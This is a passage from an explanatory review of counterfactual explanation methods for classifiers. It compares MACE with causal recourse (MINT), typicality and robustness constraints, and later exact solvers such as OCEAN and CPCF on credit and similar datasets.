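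Karimi and colleagues compared the two approaches on real German credit data for 50 people with unfavourable predictions. Actions taken from nearest counterfactuals required 39% more effort on average than MINT's for logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree. One 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years under the nearest counterfactual, whereas under MINT's recommendation he could apply the following year for $800 less. These results assume that the causal equations are right, and the researchers had estimated them by fitting linear regressions to the same kind of data.

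That assumption is the main difficulty with MINT. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that if the features a person acts on influence other features, nobody can in general guarantee the result without the true equations. More data does not solve this, because two causal models can make the same predictions for every observation and experiment but differ on what would have happened to one individual. When only the direction of the causal links is known, Karimi and colleagues propose choosing an action that succeeds with high probability.

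The causal critique applies to MACE's output as advice. It does not affect the claim that the classifier would approve a certain input, and the MINT paper still recommends counterfactuals for auditing models. It also does not require a different search method, because the researchers produced their MINT results by extending MACE's code. MACE's constraints would need some care, however, because fixing a credit score with xⱼ = x̂ⱼ correctly prevents the advice "raise your credit score" but also excludes every action that would raise the score as a side effect.

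### Valid values can describe an unusual person

A counterfactual can respect every feature's allowed range and encoding and still describe a combination of features that hardly anyone has. Parmentier and Vidal tested for this with isolation forests, which are sets of trees that split the data at random. Unusual points are usually isolated after a few splits, so a short average path through the trees marks an outlier. The constraint sets a minimum average path length for the counterfactual, chosen so that 10% of the training data are classed as outliers.

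In May 2026, Khouna, Emine and colleagues ran a similar test in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*. Both papers used exact solvers for tree ensembles (OCEAN in 2021 and CPCF in 2026), so their answers without the constraint are nearest counterfactuals, which MACE also looks for. The table gives the share of typical answers on the three datasets from the MACE paper, and the average cost of the change in the 2021 test.

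| Dataset | Typical without constraint, 2021 | Typical without constraint, 2026 | Typical with constraint, both | Cost without and with constraint, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 55% | 96% | 100% | 0.21 and 0.40 |
| Credit | 0% | 70% | 100% | 0.03 and 0.56 |
| COMPAS | 25% | 82% | 100% | 0.12 and 0.57 |

Khouna and colleagues also ran OCEAN in their own setup, and 70% of its answers on Credit were typical, the same as for CPCF, so the solvers do not explain the gap between the years. The share of typical answers must depend heavily on the details of the test, such as the other constraints and how researchers train the isolation forest. Across all ten datasets in the 2026 paper, the share ranged from 18% to 96%, so valid values did not ensure a typical person on any of them.

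On Credit in 2021, the constraint made the average cost almost 19 times as high. Parmentier and Vidal reply that this is no real trade-off, because a misleading target may not help anyone. Their argument is weaker if the model stays the same, since an applicant who reaches an unusual but approved combination still gets the loan. It is stronger if the model might change, because random forests tend to make arbitrary decisions where they have little data, and a retrained forest could easily decide differently there.

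MACE could use the same constraint, because an isolation forest is made of trees and MACE can already encode trees. This would add computation for the solver. In the 2026 tests, adding the constraint made CPCF take about 2 to 11 times as long.

### The bank may retrain its model

Even a typical counterfactual is fragile if it lies on the decision boundary, as the nearest one usually does. The applicant who saves exactly 10 thousand more scores 140, so the bank will refuse the applicant again if it has raised its requirement to 145 by then.

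Research on robust recourse looks for advice that survives such changes. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*, consider every model whose parameters lie within a distance α of the current ones. They then choose the x that minimises

max over these models θ of [ ℓ(f_θ(x), 1) + λ‖x − x̂‖₁ ],

where ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from approval, and λ sets the weight of the cost to the person. The advice must therefore do well against the least favourable model.

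In the loan example, suppose retraining can shift the weights, 1 on income and 3 on savings, by at most 0.1 in total. For someone with an income of 50 and savings of 30, the worst case is a drop in the income weight to 0.9, which lowers the score to 135. To be safe, the applicant has to save about 11.7 thousand more instead of 10 thousand, and the distance rises from 0.10 to about 0.117. MACE could find this answer if its formula included two inequalities, 0.9 × income + 3 × savings ≥ 140 and income + 2.9 × savings ≥ 140. For forests and neural networks, the possible retrained models do not reduce to such a short list of inequalities.

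Kyaw and colleagues present their algorithm as optimal for generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, when the change in the model is measured by an Lᵖ norm with any finite p ≥ 1. Their proof assumes that the worst model differs from the current one in a single weight, which is true for p = 1 but not for p = 2. For example, if both features equal 1 and the L² norm of the change is limited to α = 1, changing one weight lowers the score by at most 1, while changing both equally can lower it by √2, or about 1.41. The proof therefore establishes optimality only for p = 1, the case they tested.

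In those tests, on German credit data and US small-business loans, the algorithm clearly beat ROAR, an earlier gradient-based method. For logistic regression, the quantity being minimised was 21% to 2,500% higher with ROAR. On the small-business data, the new algorithm could also find advice that survived the worst-case model for everyone, though applicants would have to change more to follow it. For neural networks, where the algorithm relies on a linear approximation around each person, none of the methods found such advice for everyone.

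The algorithm accounts for categorical codes and actionability only after the search, by moving the finished answer to the closest valid values. On the German data, this step prevented it from reaching the highest levels of reliability. Kyaw and colleagues leave an algorithm that stays optimal under such constraints to future work.

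## How MACE compares with earlier methods and later exact solvers

Most of the earlier methods that Karimi and colleagues compared with MACE in 2020 were faster but could not guarantee finding the nearest counterfactual. Later exact solvers keep this guarantee and run faster than MACE, but each works with fewer kinds of classifier.

### How the earlier methods search

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell minimise a single quantity that adds the distance to a penalty for missing the desired output. Their program uses gradient descent, which means that it repeatedly computes the slope of this quantity and moves downhill. For the loan applicant, the quantity could be

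λ × (140 − score)² + distance,

where λ is the weight of the penalty. If the applicant saves s thousand more, the score is 30 − 3s points short and the distance is s/100. The minimum then leaves a shortfall of 1/(600λ) points. With λ = 0.001, the applicant would follow the advice and still be 1.7 points below the threshold, so the program has to raise λ and try again until the shortfall is negligible.

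The bank's score is linear, so every starting point leads to the same answer. A neural network's score can have many low points, and gradient descent may settle in one far from the lowest. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, add that categorical features need an extra penalty to keep their codes valid, and that tree ensembles have no slope to follow, so the program has to estimate one numerically, which is slow.

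Minimum Observable, a method from Google's What-If Tool, searches the dataset for the most similar person who got the other decision. It doesn't use gradients, it works with any classifier, and its counterfactual always describes a real person. But it needs access to the data, and it misses any counterfactual closer than the nearest match in the dataset. If the most similar approved customer had an income of 70 and savings of 30, the loan applicant would be given those values as a target, at a distance of 0.20, twice the minimum.

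Feature Tweaking (Tolomei et al., 2017) is designed for tree ensembles. For each path in each tree that ends in the desired class, it changes the person's features just enough to follow that path, then checks whether the whole ensemble predicts that class. Suppose three trees decide by majority vote. One approves people with savings of at least 25, another approves incomes of at least 60, and the last approves incomes of at least 90. For an applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 20, Feature Tweaking tries each change separately. Only raising income to 90 gets two votes, at a distance of 0.20. The nearest counterfactual, an income of 60 and savings of 25, is at a distance of 0.10, but Feature Tweaking never tries it because it doesn't combine changes from different trees.

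Other researchers used mixed-integer programming (MIP), which minimises a quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. A MIP solver first ignores the whole-number requirement, which leaves a much easier problem whose solution gives a lower bound on the true minimum. The solver then splits the problem into parts and discards any part whose lower bound is no better than the best answer so far. Actionable Recourse, by Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), uses MIP for linear classifiers such as logistic regression. It chooses from a fixed grid of possible changes to each feature, so a counterfactual that falls between grid points can be closer to the original input than the one it finds.

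Russell's method, also from 2019, handles linear classifiers too, and uses integer variables to select which of several intervals a feature falls in. Mohammadi and colleagues credit it with optimal distances and full coverage. Cui and colleagues had already published an integer program for optimal counterfactuals in tree ensembles in 2015. In 2020, MACE extended exact search to neural networks and put all these models in one framework.

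### Coverage in the 2020 experiment

Karimi and colleagues compared MACE with Minimum Observable, Feature Tweaking and Actionable Recourse on three datasets: Adult (45,222 people, 12 features), Credit (29,623 people, 14 features) and COMPAS (bail data on 5,278 people, 5 features). They trained a decision tree, a random forest, logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 10 units on each dataset. For every combination of model and norm, they took 500 people with the unfavourable prediction and ran each method that supported that combination. They did not test Russell's method or the one by Cui and colleagues, so none of the methods they compared with MACE was exact.

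MACE and Minimum Observable returned a valid counterfactual for everyone. Feature Tweaking at first returned none, because it treats every feature as a real number. Karimi and colleagues modified it to convert its candidates to valid values before choosing the nearest. For decision trees, the modified version covered 68% of people on Credit and 74% on COMPAS. For forests, it covered 99% and 100%. It covered no one on Adult with either model. Actionable Recourse covered everyone on Credit and COMPAS, but on Adult it covered only 18% under ℓ1 and 0.4% under ℓ∞.

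The low figures for Actionable Recourse are partly due to unfinished software. Actionable Recourse explained how to make categories mutually exclusive, but its code converted categorical columns to binary ones where it could and dropped the more complicated ones. Seven of Adult's 12 features are categorical or ordinal, so it was a particularly hard test for that code.

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, tested Feature Tweaking on forests of 100 trees and found that it failed for 41% to 93% of queries, depending on the dataset. It failed for 78.5% of queries on a seeds dataset with seven features, all numerical, so non-numerical features cannot be the only cause.

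### How much closer MACE's answers were

Karimi and colleagues report that MACE reduced the distance by an average of 70.2% on Adult, 75.4% on Credit and 21.1% on COMPAS. Averaging their detailed results gives almost the same figures for Adult and Credit, but only about 14% for COMPAS. The table shows the reductions under ℓ1, with the result for ε = 10⁻³ first and the result for ε = 10⁻⁵ second.

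| Model and competing method | Adult | Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, Minimum Observable | 80%, 81% | 66%, 96% | 5%, 5% |
| Forest, Minimum Observable | 81%, 82% | 61%, 97% | 6%, 6% |
| Logistic regression, Minimum Observable | 92%, 93% | 82%, 82% | 8%, 6% |
| Network, Minimum Observable | 92%, 93% | 85%, 96% | 3%, 3% |
| Tree, modified Feature Tweaking | no answers | 87%, 97% | 56%, 55% |
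| Forest, modified Feature Tweaking | no answers | 84%, 96% | 28%, 28% |
| Logistic regression, Actionable Recourse | 3%, 5% | 39%, 42% | 10%, 10% |

If both methods follow the same constraints, an exact search that finishes will return a counterfactual at most ε farther away than a competitor's. The experiment could therefore only measure the size of MACE's advantage, which varied widely. On COMPAS, which has five features and thousands of people, someone in the data with the opposite prediction is usually almost as close as the nearest counterfactual, so a bank with similar data would gain little from a solver.

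Each comparison covers only the people for whom both methods returned an answer, which makes one of the most impressive results very weak. Under ℓ∞ on Adult, MACE's counterfactuals were 89% to 91% closer than those of Actionable Recourse, but only two of the 500 people (0.4%) could be compared. Under ℓ1, with 90 people to compare, MACE's were 3% to 5% closer.

The choice of ε mattered most on Credit. For decision trees under ℓ1, reducing ε from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ raised the gain over Minimum Observable from 66% to 96%. On Adult, the same change added one percentage point. This is probably because many people in the Credit dataset were extremely close to the decision boundary, where an error of almost 10⁻³ can be several times the minimum distance.

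This also means that some of the Minimum Observable answers were already close. The coarser search can overshoot by at most 0.00098. If the Minimum Observable answers were all equally far away, they would have to be at a distance of 0.0033 or less for that to lower the reduction by 30 percentage points. With 14 features, a distance of 0.0033 amounts to changing one feature by less than 5% of its range. A 96% reduction in distance can therefore make little difference to the applicant.

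Karimi and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that MACE finds closer counterfactuals than earlier methods do, by the chosen distance measure. They also conclude that people would need "significantly less effort" to follow MACE's counterfactuals, but they measured only distance and did not ask any applicants how much effort the changes would take.

### Run times

The greater precision on Credit trees increased the average time per person only from 7.6 to 18.5 seconds. The next table gives the range of average times, in seconds per person, across the three datasets and three norms. Karimi and colleagues ran MACE on one processor with the Z3 solver.

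| Model | ε = 10⁻¹ | ε = 10⁻³ | ε = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.2–1.2 | 0.3–10.6 | 0.7–25.1 |
| Decision tree | 1.2–5.7 | 4.4–17.6 | 9.2–35.3 |
| Random forest | 3.2–28.1 | 8.5–69.2 | 17.2–107.8 |
| Neural network | 59–10,309 | 79–34,101 | 100–44,470 |

The competing methods averaged less than 14 seconds in every setting. For tabular models other than neural networks, MACE's times would be acceptable when explanations aren't needed immediately, such as when a bank sends them by letter. MACE took much longer on the neural network, even though it had only 20 hidden units. The longest average, for Adult under ℓ1, was 44,470 seconds, or more than 12 hours. At that rate, explaining all 500 decisions one after another would take about 257 days.

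The paper's text gives a maximum time of three hours for neural networks, which matches the detailed results only at ε = 10⁻¹, where the longest average was 2.9 hours. The text also gives less than 5 seconds for logistic regression, but the averages reach 25 seconds at the smallest ε.

### Other researchers' experience with the code

Brughmans and colleagues considered MACE for a benchmark on 40 datasets but left it out, citing its long computation times and a required encoding of categorical variables that did not fit the other models in their tests. Speed matters in one of their motivating cases, Belgian customs, which processes about 9.5 declarations per second and would need explanations at a similar pace.

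Their own method, NICE, starts from the most similar person who received the other decision and copies that person's feature values into the applicant's record until the decision changes. If the loan applicant's closest match is (70, 30), copying only the savings gives (50, 30), which is the nearest counterfactual. NICE does not guarantee the nearest one in general, but it always finds a counterfactual and needs only the model's predictions.

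Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness*, tried to use MACE to study discrimination. They wanted 100 counterfactuals per person, to see whether people had to acquire features typical of a privileged group to get a favourable decision. MACE's code could not handle their neural networks, and it took too long on decision trees and forests for some datasets. Where MACE returned counterfactuals, the median was between 5 and 9 per person in most settings.

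With logistic regression, MACE returned at least one counterfactual for 2,854 of 4,523 people on Adult, 33 of 100 on German credit data, and none of 200 on a crime dataset with 98 features. Cornacchia and colleagues do not give the reason for each failure. Counterfactuals probably existed, since the crime data are split evenly between the two classes. Time limits, settings or software faults are more plausible causes. The results do not refute the theorem behind MACE, but users of the code could not rely on the 100% coverage reported in the MACE paper.

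MACE is also missing from a recent benchmark library by Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, which includes 14 counterfactual methods.

### A faster solver for neural networks

Three of the four MACE authors worked with Mohammadi on a faster method for neural networks. It replaces the "or" in each ReLU with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the ReLU receives z and outputs z̃, and z is known to lie between l and u, the constraints are

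z̃ ≥ 0, z̃ ≥ z, z̃ ≤ u × a, z̃ ≤ z − l × (1 − a).

These constraints force z̃ = z when a = 1 and z̃ = 0 when a = 0. The encoding is exact. Tight bounds speed up solving because the solver doesn't have to try both values of a for a ReLU whose input cannot change sign.

Calculating each unit's bounds separately can make them much too wide. Mohammadi and colleagues give an example with two inputs, each between −1 and 2. One unit computes x₁ + x₂, which lies between −2 and 4, and another computes −x₁ − x₂, which lies between −4 and 2. Adding these bounds gives a range of −6 to 6 for the sum of the two units, but the sum is always 0. Their method finds tighter bounds by solving small linear problems that account for how the units are related.

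Mohammadi and colleagues also change the order of the search. MACE starts with a distance threshold of 0.5, which allows large changes to the inputs. They start with a tiny threshold and double it until they find a counterfactual, then search within the last interval. Small thresholds keep the inputs close to the person's own values, so more of the ReLUs have only one possible state. One version of their method still uses an SMT solver, another uses a MIP solver at each threshold, and a third uses the MIP solver to minimise the distance directly.

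All three were significantly faster than MACE on networks with 20 hidden units. The comparison left out the people for whom MACE timed out, so it probably understates the improvement. On networks of this size, the version that minimises distance directly was also faster than DiCE, a gradient-based method by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), and found closer counterfactuals. DiCE scaled better to large networks on Credit and Adult, but its counterfactuals were much farther away.

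In theory, the MIP methods guarantee full coverage, but in practice they sometimes failed to return a counterfactual. When Mohammadi and colleagues tested increasingly deep networks on COMPAS, the version that uses a MIP solver at each threshold covered 93.7% of people on average, and the version that minimises distance directly covered 99.1%. DiCE, which offers no guarantee, covered 96.4%. The researchers attribute the missing counterfactuals to numerical instability, which can also make the returned distances too large. They leave analysing this problem to future work.

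### Solvers for tree ensembles

For tree ensembles, the main successor was OCEAN, the 2021 mixed-integer programming method by Parmentier and Vidal. It uses one variable at each depth of each tree to indicate whether the counterfactual goes left or right. Earlier integer programs used one variable for each leaf. A forest of 100 trees with five levels of splits could need up to 3,200 variables under the earlier approach, but OCEAN needs only 500 such left/right variables.

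Parmentier and Vidal tested forests of this size with 20 people per dataset, using ℓ1 distance. They also rewrote the older method by Cui and colleagues, including a later extension. The table gives the average time per person in seconds, with ε = 10⁻³ for MACE.

| Dataset | Features | Cui and colleagues' method | MACE | OCEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11 | 28.37 | 20.60 | 1.22 |
| Credit | 14 | 5.52 | 41.25 | 1.34 |
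| COMPAS | 5 | 0.38 | 15.82 | 0.52 |
| German credit | 9 | 5.08 | 19.03 | 1.16 |
| Online news | 47 | over 900 | over 900 | 2.97 |
| Phishing | 30 | 0.94 | over 900 | 0.52 |
| Spambase | 57 | over 900 | over 900 | 2.73 |
| Student performance | 30 | 69.64 | over 900 | 1.10 |

MACE finished on the four datasets with 14 features or fewer and exceeded the 900-second limit on the four with 30 or more. The updated version of the 2015 method was faster than MACE on five of the eight datasets, so an integer program was often the better exact approach for forests even without OCEAN's improvements. MACE's total distance reached 1.2 times the optimum on Credit, its largest excess and the dataset where ε had also mattered most in 2020.

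OCEAN's advantage may be slightly smaller than these times suggest. Khouna and colleagues, who compared exact solvers in May 2026, say that Parmentier and Vidal left out the time needed to build the optimisation model and reported only the solver's time. This omission could not explain the gap on the four datasets where MACE ran for more than 15 minutes.

Raevskaya and Lehtonen returned to logical formulas in 2025 with a method based on maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT). A MaxSAT solver must satisfy some conditions but may break others for a penalty. Suppose a forest splits savings at 25 and 30. For the loan applicant, who has 20, breaking the conditions "savings at most 25" and "savings at most 30" would add a penalty of 0.05 each. Raising savings just above 30 breaks both, so the total penalty is 0.10, which equals the averaged ℓ1 distance. The solver can therefore minimise the distance directly,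 without MACE's series of thresholds.

CPCF, a solver Khouna and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses constraint programming, which works with variables that have a limited set of values, so it records only whether savings are up to 25, between 25 and 30, or above 30. This loses nothing, because a forest's prediction doesn't change when savings move within an interval.

Khouna and colleagues compared CPCF, OCEAN, MaxSAT and MACE on ten datasets. MaxSAT was the fastest for most forests in which each tree casts one vote. CPCF did best when trees contribute numerical scores, as they do in scikit-learn's forests and in XGBoost, a type of boosted ensemble. For forests of 100 trees that used scores, CPCF's median time was between 1.4 and 11.6 seconds, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN. Much of this difference came from building the models, as solving them took about equally long.

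MACE was the fastest in one of 3,380 comparisons, which cover 1,690 configurations with two measures of time each. Some of these are settings in which Khouna and colleagues did not run MACE, such as XGBoost, so the count overstates how many direct comparisons MACE lost. However, they found MACE clearly slower in the default tests where they did run it.

Thibaut Vidal co-wrote both OCEAN and CPCF, so the two benchmarks are not fully independent. However, most of MACE's own authors also reported that it was slow, in their case with neural networks. OCEAN and CPCF handle only tree ensembles, and the solver by Mohammadi and colleagues was built for ReLU networks. A bank that uses one kind of model can choose the matching solver, but none of the three covers all four model types in the MACE experiment.

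Even a solver that takes a few seconds must start again for each person. The counterfactual maps that Khouna, Ferry and Vidal proposed in 2026 do most of the computation in advance. They divide a forest's inputs into regions within which every input receives the same decision, and index those regions by location. The nearest counterfactual is then in the nearest region with the other decision. On COMPAS, the preparation took 0.2 seconds and 1,000 exact answers took another 1.4 seconds, compared with 619 seconds for OCEAN. On a breast cancer dataset with nine features, the preparation alone took more than nine minutes. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the depth of the forest, and the largest dataset in these tests had only 23 features.
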